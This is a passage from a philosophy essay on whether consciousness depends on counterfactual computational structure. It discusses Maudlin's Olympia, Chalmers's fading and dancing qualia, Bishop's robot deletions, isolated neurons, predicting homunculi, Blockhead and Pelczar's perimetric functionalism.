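So Hardcastle keeps the supervenience premise by giving up the necessity premise, but this has a serious drawback. A machine's current activity does not determine which operation it is performing. If it takes in 2 and 2 and gives out 4, it might be adding or multiplying, and she agrees that only its responses to other numbers would tell us which. With arithmetic, we can accept that the machine did something that fits both. It is much harder to accept that there is no fact about whether something has a toothache or an itch.

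Under her distinction, a brain whose isolated neurons follow recordings has lost its program and is no longer a conscious system, but the experience still occurs. She writes that for a materialist, a particular conscious state just is the right neurons firing in the right order, "or whatever", and these neurons do fire in that order. Anyone who finds the leaves case hard to accept will want a reason to treat the neurons differently, and she does not give one in her reply.

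### Klein on superfluous structure

Another approach is to deny that running a program on one tape requires the equipment for all the others. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes that whether a system runs a program depends on the dispositions of the material that does the computing. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, as salt tends to dissolve in water. For Klein, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the material's intrinsic properties, so extra structure elsewhere is irrelevant. On this view, a system can run a program on some inputs and not on others.

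This works well for Klara. If somebody removes gears that play no part in the toothache run, the remaining gears still turn one another as before, and she still runs the program on that tape. The severed synapse is harmless for the same reason.

Olympia's arm, which shares no gears with Klara, is a harder case. Klein discusses it in a later paper, *Olympia and Other O-Machines*. An O-machine, in Alan Turing's work, is a Turing machine that can also consult an "oracle", which supplies answers in a single step, with no account of how it finds them. Klein argues that a machine that merely reproduces a prepared series of changes is an O-machine, even if it would have behaved like a Turing machine on other inputs. On this view, a machine's kind depends on its basic operations, which are the points where someone could intervene and change the course of the computation. Olympia still computes, but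 not as a Turing machine does, so she is not a counterexample to the claim that some Turing machine could be conscious.

Under the first premise, any system running the program will have the toothache, and Klein's classification gives a principled reason for excluding Olympia. But the full table of responses then no longer determines which program a system is running, because two machines can match on every line and still differ in architecture. So the functionalist now relies on how the machine gets from one state to the next, which is roughly what Maudlin thought was missing.

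In 2012, Gary Bartlett objected to Klein's 2008 proposal. He argued that a system must be sensitive to its input to plausibly count as computing, since otherwise rocks and pails of water would qualify. He also argued that Klein fails to reconcile computational theories of experience with the supervenience of experience on activity. In the four-step example, if a machine that works on only seven of the eight tapes can still run the program, presumably so can a machine that works on only three, or one. But a machine that works on only one tape need not be sensitive to anything, and a film of the run also works on only one. The dispositions of the machine's remaining parts have to distinguish it from the film.

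Whether Klein's approach can exclude isolated neurons depends on which dispositions count. A neuron in a bath keeps its own dispositions. If a stand-in sends it the usual impulses, it fires just as it did in the brain, and its intrinsic properties change in the same way. But neuron A's firing no longer tends to make neuron B fire, and that disposition belongs to the pair and their connection. A computation in which neurons affect one another needs dispositions of this kind, so Klein's approach can exclude the isolated neurons only if it counts connections as part of the material. If the stand-in instead forces the neuron to fire directly, even the neuron's own disposition to respond to impulses goes unused.

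### Barnes on what the input does

Eric Barnes, in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), argues that in any computation the input must be an active cause of the computational activity, and that Maudlin's Olympia fails this condition. On the toothache run, the water levels do not affect the arm. The arm drains trough 1 because the builder left a rod there, and it would have knocked the rod whatever the level. Olympia's behaviour depends on the tape, since a different tape would have set off a copy of Klara, but the tape does not produce that behaviour on this run. Hall calls these two kinds of causation dependence and production, and Barnes requires production.

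This is the most direct of the replies, and it explains why Olympia seems like a trick. But a slightly more active machine would avoid this objection. Suppose the arm has no motor of its own, and at each trough the float, held at the expected level by the water, closes a switch that powers the arm's next step. The water now helps to move the arm, while the copies of Klara remain idle, there only for other tapes. If Barnes's condition requires only that the input be an active cause, this machine meets it with hardly more activity than the original.

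Maudlin could then jam the copies as before, but the remaining arm would now respond to its tape, continuing if the water is right and stopping if it is wrong. It is therefore harder to dismiss as computing a constant function, and the second premise may no longer rule out its having a toothache.

Barnes's condition can be applied to isolated neurons in two ways. In the circuit where sensors drive A and B, and a recording drives C, the outside input is still an active cause of what A and B do, but not of what C does. If the condition concerns only the input to the system as a whole, it is unclear whether this circuit meets it. If it applies at every step, so that each part's input must help to cause what that part does, C fails because the signals it should have received from A and B play no part in its firing. When every neuron follows a recording, neither the outside input nor the signals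 between neurons cause any of the firing, so the condition fails on either reading and the system does not perform the computation. Whether experience is lost as well depends on the first two premises, and Barnes aimed only to show that a computational theory of consciousness remains tenable.

### Mallah's derailable computer

Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, considers machines much like Maudlin's with its backup copies jammed. His definition of implementation builds on Chalmers's and still requires that a system would respond correctly from unused states too. He illustrates this requirement with a digital clock that counts from 0 to 7 and then starts again. The clock goes from 2 to 5 in three ticks, so it seems to obey the rule "2 leads to 5". But if a program also requires 5 to lead to 2, the clock fails to implement it, because from 5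 it would have reached 0 in three ticks.

Mallah's reply to Maudlin concerns a computer that works normally on one input but "derails" on any other because its backup machinery is missing. He agrees that it no longer runs the original program, but it does run a related one, which he thinks may be enough for consciousness. By contrast, a system that merely replays a film shows the right activity without checking at each step whether it is still on course, so it implements no computation of interest and cannot be conscious.

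If we remove Olympia's copies of Klara and connect each float to a brake on the arm, the arm completes its run on the expected tape and stops at the first wrong water level on the other seven. This machine gives Klara's result on only one tape in eight, but on all eight it follows a definite rule, which is to continue if the level is right and stop otherwise. Without the floats, the arm follows a rule that does not depend on the water.

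The brake never acts on the expected tape either. Somebody could place a piece of metal behind it, touching nothing, that would keep it from gripping if a float pulled it. Mallah would then have to say that the metal turns a machine that may be conscious into one that cannot be, which raises Maudlin's puzzle again with a smaller idle part. The machine in which each float powers the next step responds to all eight tapes exactly as the braked one does, but its checking is part of what moves the arm, so nobody can disable the check without changing the activity. Mallah's phrase about checking at every step covers both designs, but only the second answers Maudlin's puzzle.

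He also argues against the idea that activity alone matters. In his example, switches are wired so that each responds to its neighbours on a two-dimensional grid, but they are piled in a heap with a tangle of extra wires. We would learn little about the grid by watching the switches, but we could discover it by tracing what causes what. If unconnected switches happened to flip at random in the same pattern, they would not be running the grid's program. This is right about computation, but Maudlin could agree with all of it, because the unconnected switches pass no signals to each other and so their physical activity is different. The example shows that the activity of the switches is not enough, but it leaves open whether a difference in idle parts matters when everything active is the same.

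The random switches closely resemble isolated neurons, and on Mallah's account both have the same status as the film. An electrode playing back a recording delivers each pulse regardless of what the other neurons are doing. To turn the arrangement into a derailable computer, someone would have to make the electrode at C wait until it detected pulses from A and B. C would then fall silent if either of them failed. But A and B would now be helping to make C fire, through the electrode, so C would no longer be isolated.

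### One condition for both cases

Replay supports too few counterfactuals, while Olympia supports all of them but does so through idle parts. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (June 2026) tries to exclude both by requiring that the parts that would carry a system's alternative responses also help produce its present state. It calls such parts "load-bearing".

Its example has two registers, x and y, and an input u:

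x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) XOR u(t)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two terms is 1. The value of x is also the output. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, and the input stays at 0, the output runs 1, 0, 1, 0. A playback device that has stored those four digits can display them too. If y starts at 1 instead, both registers stay at 1 and the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, but the playback device still shows 1, 0, 1, 0.

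The working system reads and rewrites register y at every step, so the part that would respond to interference also produces the current output. An Olympia built for this task would play back 1, 0, 1, 0 and keep a stopped pair of registers as a backup. If somebody interfered, the backup registers would produce the right answer, but they would have played no part in the run until then.

Olympia's armature carries out the run while the copies of Klara sit idle. The paper mistakenly describes the armature as the idle component, which could be removed without affecting the run. The condition still applies once the roles are corrected.

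A more serious difficulty is that the requirement that parts be at work looks like an addition to the paper's definition of an "intrinsic" way of grouping a system's physical states, and it needs its own defence. The paper derives the requirement from that definition, which says that an intrinsic grouping belongs to the system and does not depend on an observer. Among other things, interventions must produce systematic changes, and the structure must survive a change of labels. The paper says that idle components fail these two tests. But if somebody pulls the block out of a copy of Klara, Olympia's behaviour changes systematically, and relabelling her parts does not make the copy any less connected.

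This is a reasonable addition, and Maudlin ended with something similar. He allowed that consciousness might require computational structure, provided that the system's physical activity directly supports the counterfactuals. An ordinary neuron shows what this could mean. When A and B both fire, C's threshold makes C respond to the two signals together, and the same threshold would have kept C silent if only one had arrived. The same working part therefore determines C's response to all four combinations of A and B firing or not firing.

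Silent neurons are a harder case. An inhibitory neuron that would have held C back by firing might stay quiet throughout an experience. If it counts as idle, the condition excludes it from the structure that matters, and cutting its link to C makes no difference to the experience. Maudlin would welcome that result, but the brain's program would be missing a rule. If the neuron's silence counts as a contribution, because C would have responded differently to a pulse, then the slack chains between Olympia's floats and the copies of Klara seem to contribute in the same way. The register example avoids this problem because the machine physically reads a 0 just as it reads a 1. There may be no comparable process in a synapse that carries no pulse.

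Isolated neurons fail the condition however this question is settled. They are not idle, since they all fire on time, and each may still use its own threshold if the stand-in sends it impulses. But forcing A to fire or keeping it silent has no effect on B, so no part of the arrangement, working or idle, preserves the neurons' former responses to one another. On the paper's account, the brain's computational structure is gone. The paper claims only that if experience depends on that structure, a system with the same structure has the same experience.

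## Replacing neurons gradually and deleting unused responses gradually

Maudlin uses gradual change only in passing, when he lets Olympia's chains rust. Two other philosophers base their arguments on it and reach opposite conclusions. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines replacing a brain's neurons with chips one by one, and argues that experience depends only on how the parts affect one another. Mark Bishop imagines removing a robot's unused responses one by one, and argues that what a system would have done cannot matter to its experience.

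### Chips that keep every link

The chips come from a reply to Searle, who held that only the right kind of material could give words a meaning. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, imagined chips replacing more and more of your brain cells, each with the same input–output function as the cell it replaced. You would keep talking exactly as before. If Searle were right, Pylyshyn argued, you would eventually stop meaning anything by your words, and they would become noises that the circuits made you produce. Pylyshyn found this hard to believe. Chalmers later used the same replacement to argue about experience rather than meaning.

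Chalmers wants to show that any system with the same fine-grained organization as a conscious one has the same experiences. His notion of organization includes the unused lines of the table as well as the trace.

Suppose a silicon system with your organization would feel nothing. There could then be a series of brains between you and it, each with slightly more silicon than the last. In the first, a chip does the work of a single neuron, with converters that turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Once a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, a digital connection can replace the converters between the two chips, and one chip still responds to the other.

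Experience has to disappear somewhere in this series. If it vanishes all at once, replacing one neuron with a chip removes a whole field of experience, and swapping the two back and forth could switch it off and on. Chalmers thinks this would require abrupt jumps in the laws of nature unlike any we know. If experience fades instead, someone halfway along has only faded experience. Chalmers calls him Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He may complain about a noise that he experiences only as a distant rumble. Joe is alert and rational, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that Joe's experience never faded.

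This argument depends on the causal links between the parts of Joe's brain. Each chip fires when the old neuron would have, and it would also have responded as the neuron would to any other set of signals. Everything that goes into noticing, comparing and judging therefore works as it did before. If someone asks Joe whether the red is darker than the red of a scarf, he looks and answers. That is why Chalmers can say that Joe judges the uniforms to be bright red, and not just that Joe says they are.

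Searle suggested that the person might know he was going blind and want to cry out, while hearing his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that the person could not form such a new belief without some difference in the processing. There is none, because the remaining neurons do what they always did and the chips do what the replaced neurons did.

Chalmers accepts that experience can fade. It fades when people fall asleep, but their functioning fades too, and they do not believe that they are wide awake. Some patients who have lost their sight insist that they can see, but he attributes this to a fault in how they form beliefs, which Joe does not have. He extends the argument to cases where tiny people replace the neurons, or where a single tiny person does all their jobs in turn and keeps a written record of each neuron's state. In the second case the links would run through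 marks on paper, and he thinks the experience would still be there.

Mogensen replies by appealing to vagueness in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. If consciousness has no sharp boundary, some brains in the series may be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, so it is less obvious that anyone must be both conscious and badly mistaken. Someone who distrusts a silicon brain's reports might also ask why the reports of Joe's half-silicon brain deserve any more trust.

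### Switching circuits

Chalmers thinks he has a stronger argument. If silicon turned red experiences into blue ones, two brains somewhere in the series would differ in at most a tenth of their parts and still have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines installing the second brain's silicon circuit in the first as a backup, with a switch between it and the neurons it copies. If the first brain were yours, flipping the switch back and forth should make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, but you would notice no change, however closely you paid attention. Chalmers calls these switching experiences "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience) and finds them even less credible than fading qualia.

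Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find dancing qualia absurd. He thinks introspection could well miss a real change in experience if the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front are exactly the same after the switch. This seems right against someone whose only argument is the dancing case. Anyone who suspects that the silicon circuit is missing something will not expect the rest of the brain to detect it, since the rest of the brain receives only the circuit's output.

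The switch also produces some half-isolated neurons, which Chalmers discusses only briefly. When the silicon circuit takes over, the neurons it copies can still receive their usual signals and fire as before, but they no longer affect anything. He treats this "dangling" circuit as irrelevant to the system's organization and assumes that the experience goes with whichever circuit is in use. Someone who thinks that firing alone produces experience would have to say that the experience of red might continue in the disconnected neurons.

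### A wheel that loses its brake

Bishop introduces his argument with a machine that Turing described. A wheel has three positions, q₁, q₂ and q₃, and clicks round to the next one every second unless a lever brake holds it still. A lamp lights when the wheel is at q₃. The machine's table has six transitions. With the brake off, q₁ leads to q₂, q₂ to q₃ and q₃ to q₁. With the brake on, each position leads back to itself.

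If the brake stays off and the wheel starts at q₁, it goes through q₁, q₂, q₃, q₁, q₂, q₃, q₁, and the lamp lights at the third and sixth steps. This run uses only three of the machine's six transitions. Suppose the brake works by gripping a notch at each position. Filing away the notch at q₁ deletes an unused transition, because the wheel will now leave q₁ whether the brake is on or off. That leaves five of the original six transitions. Filing away the notch at q₂ leaves four, and filing away the notch at q₃ leaves three. With the brake off, the wheel and lamp behave the same after each deletion, because the brake doesn't touch the notches while it is off.

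Bishop imagines a robot, R₁, whose program has the organization that Chalmers says is enough for experience. R₁ faces a red square that never moves and keeps reporting the square's colour. Bishop then deletes, one by one, the branches the program would have taken if its input had been different. In the end R₁ can follow only one path, like a second robot, R₂, which gets its sequence of states from an arbitrary physical object by Putnam's method.

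If R₁ sees bright red and R₂ sees nothing, some robot in between must be the first whose experience is no longer bright red. That robot differs from the one before it only in lacking a sequence of states that neither robot entered. Bishop thinks it implausible that deleting parts of a program that never run could change the robot's experience. He concludes that R₁ and R₂ have the same experience, and that if a program can produce experience, every open physical system has it.

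Bishop's argument is modelled on Chalmers's, but its main premise is different. Chalmers rules out fading because Joe would be wrong about his own experience, while Bishop rules it out because the deleted states were idle. That is close to Maudlin's premise that the same activity brings the same experience. The gradual steps add little, because deleting every unused branch at once would also remove nothing that was active.

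The deletions also stop short of R₂. A wheel with no notches still turns itself, and if set at q₂ it will go on to q₃. In the stripped-down robot, each step still causes the next. To get from there to a rock, Bishop has to replace the running machinery with something else that passes through a matching series of states, and deleting unused branches never does that. Even if no deletion removes the robot's experiences, it follows only that a robot with one path open to it can have experiences, and Bishop needs a further argument to extend that conclusion to a rock.

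### Chalmers's reply and Bishop's answer

The conference talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006) presents Bishop's challenge as a dilemma. If computation involves little or no causation, the arguments about rocks and walls imply that it depends too much on the observer to explain consciousness. Requiring Chalmers's strong conditionals avoids this problem, but it makes computation depend on transitions the system never makes, which are the ones Bishop deletes.

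Chalmers objected that deleting responses, unlike his own replacement of neurons with chips, changes the system's organization. The chips preserve all of a brain's responses, whereas R₂ does not respond to its input at all and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop answers by imagining that R₁'s program is complete, but damage to the link from its camera leaves a red square permanently in its frame store, the device that holds the current image. R₁ will now report a red square whatever is in front of it, so it is as insensitive to the scene as R₂. But its program reads the same numbers as it would if the square were there. Bishop concludes that its experience must be the same too, as when a person hallucinates something red.

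Chalmers agrees that such a system could be conscious, but thinks his objection still holds. A blind person also receives no visual input. His concern is whether the internal cognitive processes would still respond differently if things had gone differently, and in the damaged robot they would. If somebody changed the image in the frame store to a blue square, R₁ would report blue, while a robot that had lost every unused branch would still report red. He finds it most plausible that an ordinary person and a blind person are both conscious, but that a humanoid programmed in advance to go through one particular series of brain states is not.

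He also thinks Bishop's deletions would gradually destroy the system's beliefs. If so, the robots halfway along are more like somebody falling asleep than like Joe, whose beliefs stay the same while his experience supposedly fades. However, they would seem wide awake to anyone who watched only this run.

Chalmers responds to the question of how an unused response could affect experience by saying that it is hard to see how any physical property could. He thinks the laws connecting the physical world with experience are contingent, so a law based on what a system is disposed to do seems to him no stranger than one based only on what it is doing. This is a fair answer to the charge of absurdity, but it gives no reason to prefer his law, and someone who thinks experience follows the firing of neurons could defend their own law the same way.

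Bishop (2009), in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, considers the objection that deleting a transition physically alters the robot, just as filing a notch off the wheel removes some metal, so R₁ and R₂ must differ physically. In his discussion, a compiler prepares the robot's code and strips out the branches that a known input will not need. Bishop points out that if the experimenters had chosen a dull blue square, the compiler would have prepared different code. The whole system of robot, compiler and surroundings is therefore still sensitive to what the square might have been.

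But this sensitivity ends when the compiler finishes. If somebody swaps the square afterwards, or changes one of the robot's states halfway through, the code still runs the same way. The film of Alice's dream was sensitive in the same limited way. Chalmers's humanoid could have this kind of sensitivity too, and Chalmers would still deny that it was conscious.

### Isolating neurons one at a time

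Recorded signals can also isolate neurons gradually. In the ring of three neurons, we first cut the link from A to B and use an electrode to play B's recorded firing back into it. We then do the same to C, and finally to A. The firing pattern stays the same at every stage.

When B is isolated and the recording is about to make it fire, the ring moves to the correct next state only from the four states in which A is firing. Isolating C reduces the number to two, and then isolating A reduces it to one.

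| Changes made so far | Wheel: transitions left, of 6 | Wheel: transitions used on the run and still working | Ring: states with the right successor, of 8 | Ring: links still carrying the pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| One | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Two | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Three | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If chips replaced the three neurons instead, the ring would keep all eight correct successors and all three working links. Bishop's wheel keeps the three transitions it uses and loses only unused ones, but each cut in the ring removes a link that was carrying the pulse. So a person could accept everything Bishop says about unused branches and still think that isolating neurons ends an experience.

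Mallah (2009), in *The partial brain thought experiment*, takes Bishop's series in the stronger sense, in which the new parts have the correct physical activity but the wrong causal relationships. He responds with a series in which someone removes parts of a brain and sends the remainder exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent, so the remainder works as before. Since this can continue until hardly any brain is left, consciousness has to disappear along the way. Mallah argues that it becomes more and more partial, without fading.

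Neurons that still have their links get the right signals from a neighbour isolated by recording, much as they would from Mallah's apparatus, even though that neighbour no longer responds to other neurons. The only difference is that the isolated neighbour is still there and still firing. Someone who thinks firing is enough can say that it keeps its share of the experience. The rest of the brain offers no evidence for this, because it would behave in the same way if that neuron were removed and the apparatus supplied its signals.

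The drawback of Mallah's answer is that his shrinking subject keeps talking as though nothing were missing. Someone who is still partly conscious therefore says, and perhaps believes, many false things, which is uncomfortably close to Joe's situation. Mallah himself notes that a dualist could use the partial brain to attack the fading argument.

### Whether anybody is still judging

Suppose a spectator watches the same basketball game twice, with identical sights and sounds. The second time, technicians isolate her neurons one by one, using recordings from the first. She says the uniforms are bright red, just as she did before. Whether Chalmers's argument supports the claim that her experience survives depends partly on which neurons the technicians isolate first.

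If they start with the visual areas, the parts of her brain that form opinions still work. They receive their usual signals and would form a different opinion if they received different ones, so she really does judge that she is seeing bright red. If her visual experience has faded, she is in much the same position as Joe, and the argument has some force. Zuboff similarly supposed that a shell could replace the visual cortex without changing what the person saw. Chalmers could answer that she has a defect that Joe lacks, because she would go on reporting red if the players changed their shirts. That would put her closer to the patients who deny their blindness, although her reasoning is sound and Chalmers holds that theirs is not.

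If the technicians start with the areas that form opinions, she would lose her judgement first. Her visual areas would still respond to a change of shirts, but the response would have no further effect, and her mouth would produce the words "bright red" at the scheduled time. Joe's mistake was so hard to believe because he was a rational judge of his own experience, which she would no longer be.

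She may still be judging even if she could not have said anything else. People looking straight at something red often cannot believe that it is blue. Someone might also be ready to force a particular answer out of her but never need to, because she looks at the uniforms and gives that answer unprompted. Her answer would be inevitable but would still express what she thought. The same may be true of Bishop's robot after the deletions, if it still reads the square and the reading leads to the report.

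When recordings drive every neuron, that defence is no longer available. The spectator would say the same words with her eyes shut, and even when her eyes are open, the uniforms play no part in producing those words. At most her words repeat a judgement she made at the first game, as a tape of her voice would. Chalmers says of a system that is all dark inside that "there is nobody in there to be wrong". Her case is similar in that, even if she feels nothing, she is not making a mistaken judgement about it. The fading argument therefore gives no reason to expect her experience to survive once every neuron is isolated, but it does not show that the experience ends. Someone who thinks that firing causes experience can accept that she has stopped judging and still maintain that she sees red, but they cannot use her words as evidence.

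## Stand-ins that work out what the missing neurons would have done

The spectator at the basketball game could say "bright red" with her eyes shut because the technicians had fixed every signal in advance. A predicting stand-in would instead monitor the court and compute what each missing neuron would have done, so if the players changed their shirts, she would report the new colour. Such a device poses a harder problem for functionalists than a recording does, because the brain again responds correctly to whatever happens in front of it.

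### Homunculi that call out

Cuda (1985) imagines a case that sounds very similar in *Against Neural Chauvinism*. Like Pylyshyn's chip example, it was a reply to Searle, who denied that copying every neuron's functional role in other hardware would be enough for consciousness.

In Cuda's thought experiment, a homunculus (a tiny person) replaces a neuron and reads the neurons around it. Later, homunculi call out the states their neurons would have been in and keep track of one another's calls.

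These homunculi are still in contact with each other, although "would have been in" suggests prediction. Suppose three of them replace the neurons in the circuit where C fires only if A and B have both just fired. A's homunculus watches one sensor and calls "firing" or "silent". B's does the same with the other sensor. C's homunculus calls "firing" one step after it hears two calls of "firing". If somebody gags A's homunculus, C's does not call "firing". If somebody shouts "firing" from A's seat while A's sensor is off, C's homunculus treats that call like any other.

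The calls are therefore links that use sound instead of nerve fibre. All 32 lines of the circuit's table still hold, and Chalmers would say the causal topology is the same. A functionalist who accepted wires and radio in Zuboff's story can also accept shouting, as long as the homunculi keep the right timing.

### Homunculi that work alone

Now take the calls away. Put the real neurons back, but cut the links from A and B to C and leave a homunculus in charge of C, with an electrode to make it fire. The homunculus cannot see or hear A and B. It has a wiring diagram, a note of the starting state and a view of both sensors, and it works out privately what the whole network would be doing. On two slips of paper, a and b, it writes what A and B should be doing now, with x and y again standing for the sensors:

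a(t+1) = x(t)

b(t+1) = y(t)

C(t+1) = a(t) × b(t)

As long as only the sensors affect A and B, slip a matches A and slip b matches B, so C fires exactly when it would have before. The homunculus is right for all four input patterns. It also passes what appears to be the full test, because suitable inputs can bring up each of the table's 32 lines, and the circuit then does what that line specifies.

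The difference appears when an experimenter bypasses the sensors. Suppose the first sensor is off and the second is on, so the input drives only B, while the experimenter stimulates A directly. The original C would receive two signals and fire. The homunculus keeps C silent because it wrote 0 for A, whose sensor was off.

| Sensors | Interference with A | A and B | Original C | C with the homunculus |
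|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | None | Both fire | Fires | Fires |
| Only the first on | None | Only A fires | Silent | Silent |
| Only the second on | None | Only B fires | Silent | Silent |
| Both off | None | Neither fires | Silent | Silent |
| Only the second on | Somebody makes A fire | Both fire | Fires | Silent |
| Both on | Somebody silences A | Only B fires | Silent | Fires |

Four input patterns and four ways of setting A and B give sixteen combinations. The homunculus is right on all four combinations that arise without interference and on six of the other twelve, the number expected from tossing a coin.

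### Two ways of depending on A

With the homunculus in place, whether C would have fired if A had been silent depends on why A was silent. If A's sensor had been off, the homunculus would have noticed, and C would have been silent too. If somebody had kept A from firing while both sensors were on, C would still have fired.

C and A are correlated here because the sensor causes both. Similarly, low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings rain, so the needle is a good guide to the weather, but moving it would not stop the rain. In the original circuit, C depended on A under intervention, meaning that changing A alone could change C.

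At least on Chalmers's definition, a program's rules require the states of A and B to cause C's next state, so intervening on A and B must be able to change what C does next. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2021) similarly distinguishes the combinatorial level of description, which specifies local dependencies between a system's elements, from the finite-state level, which doesn't specify them.

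The equation C(t+1) = A(t) × B(t) holds whenever nobody interferes with the circuit, but that isn't enough to make it one of the circuit's rules. C(t+2) = x(t) × y(t) also holds under those conditions, yet it leaves out A and B and is only a consequence of the rules. To find out whether one register reads another, an engineer changes the second and watches the first. Similarly, two programs that sort a list by different methods give identical results, but we count them as different programs because their intermediate steps differ.

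If the homunculus also watched the experimenter's electrode, it would get the fifth and sixth rows of the table right. But a drug or a knock to the bench might also make A fire, or A might misfire with no outside cause. To be right about A whatever happens to it, the homunculus would have to look at A, and then C would no longer be isolated.

### Where the computation has gone

The slips of paper now do for C what A and B used to do. If somebody changes the 0 on slip a to 1 before the homunculus next moves, the homunculus will treat A as firing. So the circuit's program is still running, with the slips in place of A and B. The two neurons still fire, but they have no effect on C.

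Unlike playing back a recording, using these stand-ins involves running something like the original program. If every neuron in a network of 1,000 had its own homunculus, each simulating the whole network, there would be 1,000 complete simulations and a million simulated neurons. A computational functionalist should expect any experience to belong to the simulations. There might be one subject or a thousand (Zuboff would say one, since the simulations are all alike), but the isolated neurons would not affect the number. Someone who thinks that firing itself causes experience would expect the neurons to have the experience as well, and could treat the homunculi as a complicated way to time the firing.

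The homunculus could also look the answer up instead of simulating. For C, it needs a card with four lines, one for each pattern of the two sensors. For a network with a longer memory, the card needs a line for every possible history of inputs. Two sensors have just over a million possible histories (4¹⁰) over ten steps, and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ over a hundred.

### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

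The best-known machine of this kind comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was arguing against the idea that to be intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason, is to have the capacity to give sensible answers to any series of remarks.

People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so Block imagines a large, well-funded team listing every one in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. They store the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It never runs out of sensible answers within the hour, and a longer list would cover a longer test. Block adds that the method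 extends to a robot that behaves intelligently in every situation, provided its senses can deliver only a finite number of patterns.

He concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He rules out at least one method, looking everything up, but this does not commit him to thinking that only human methods count. He imagines Martians whose minds work very differently from ours and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

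Block considers the objection that any intelligent machine would owe its intelligence to its programmers. He replies that a machine with general means of learning and solving problems would produce its own answers, whereas someone on the programming team thought of every pun his machine makes. He compares his machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his chess ability from them. Block isn't sure what he would conclude if humans turned out to work by looking things up, but he says the evidence is against it. He also admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that the machine lacks.

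That gap makes it hard to apply Block's verdict to every predicting stand-in. The homunculus with the card is echoing whoever wrote it, while the one with the slips is carrying out the steps now and may have whatever richness the original network had. But in both arrangements C echoes the homunculus, as the chess player echoed the grandmasters, so a correct response from C is no evidence that A, B and C still form a working circuit. Block's argument is also about thought, so someone could accept it and still leave open whether something that looks up its answers might feel pain.

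### Pelczar's brain surface

A functionalist can resist all this by asking why anything besides the dependence of output on input should matter. Pelczar defends this reply at length in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. He divides the brain into an input surface (the neurons that receive signals from the body), an output surface (the neurons that send signals back to it) and the internal wiring between them. His "perimetric functionalism" identifies beliefs, desires and other cognitive properties with the states of the two surfaces and how the output surface would respond to the input surface. On his view, the wiring matters only because it supports those responses.

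Pelczar's test case is Blockhead, a body controlled by a vast workbook of spreadsheets. Each sheet lists the possible states of the senses and, for each state, the right signal to send to the muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. With only one sheet, Blockhead would always respond to the same input in the same way, and could not learn. Pelczar concedes that the universe has too few resources to build it. Mainstream functionalists say Blockhead would have no mind, but he says that if its surfaces matched yours, its mind would be just like yours.

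He gives two main arguments. First, our beliefs and desires are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of them, and the brain's input-output features are primarily responsible for that behaviour. Second, evolution selected brains for intelligence by selecting them for what they made bodies do, and wiring mattered only as a means to that end. He accepts that an opponent can resist both arguments by saying that cognition is partly a matter of how the brain does its job. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether anyone can give a good reason to think that the wiring matters.

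David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson say that Blockhead's earlier states play the wrong kind of part in causing its later ones, because somebody has written everything down in advance. Pelczar replies by imagining a demon who wrote down, before you were born, every way your brain might ever respond. This would not deprive you of a mind, he argues. He then supposes that your brain states have no power to bring about their successors, and that at each moment the demon uses your earlier brain states and present input to look up the next state, then puts your brain into it. Some early modern philosophers thought that God did this for everything in the world, and Pelczar finds it incredible that you would have no beliefs if they were right.

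That seems correct, but it doesn't apply to isolated neurons, because the demon looks at the brain before he chooses a page. If an experimenter stimulated A, the demon would take that into account, so he is a link, like Cuda's homunculi. To get a predicting stand-in, we would have to let him see only the outside input, and Pelczar's example gives no reason to think that your mind would survive that change.

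Blockhead is also less like a set of isolated neurons than it seems. Its successive states depend on one another under intervention, since everything it does may change after somebody opens the wrong sheet. It fails Chalmers's definition because it has no separate part for each neuron, so one open sheet has to stand for the state of all of them at once. Isolated neurons are separate parts, but their states don't depend on one another in this way.

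### What perimetric functionalism allows

Under perimetric functionalism, the small circuit loses its perimetric properties once the homunculus takes over. A and B are its input surface and C is its output surface, with nothing between them, and C no longer responds to A and B. Pelczar could say that the input surface has moved, because he defines it as whatever the outside world directly affects, which is now the homunculus. The whole apparatus would then pass, but it would pass equally well without A and B.

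In a larger brain, the stand-ins could monitor the sensory neurons and drive every neuron further in, including the motor neurons. Stimulating a sensory neuron would then have its usual effect on behaviour, even though no interior neuron affected any other. Perimetric functionalism implies that the person's beliefs would be unchanged in this case.

Pelczar accepts similar consequences. He imagines a part of the brain that is in one state when you believe something and in another when you disbelieve it. A surgeon switches this part from the disbelief state to the belief state and rewires it at the same moment, so that nothing else in the brain changes. Pelczar says you still disbelieve. He compares the part to a wooden rod that spins a magnet to produce a field. The rod has always turned when there was a field, but if it comes loose from the magnet, turning it won't produce one.

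If he is right, the firing of an isolated interior neuron has no bearing on what anyone believes. This type of functionalist can say that the mind survives when the links are cut without having to say that the pattern of neurons survives.

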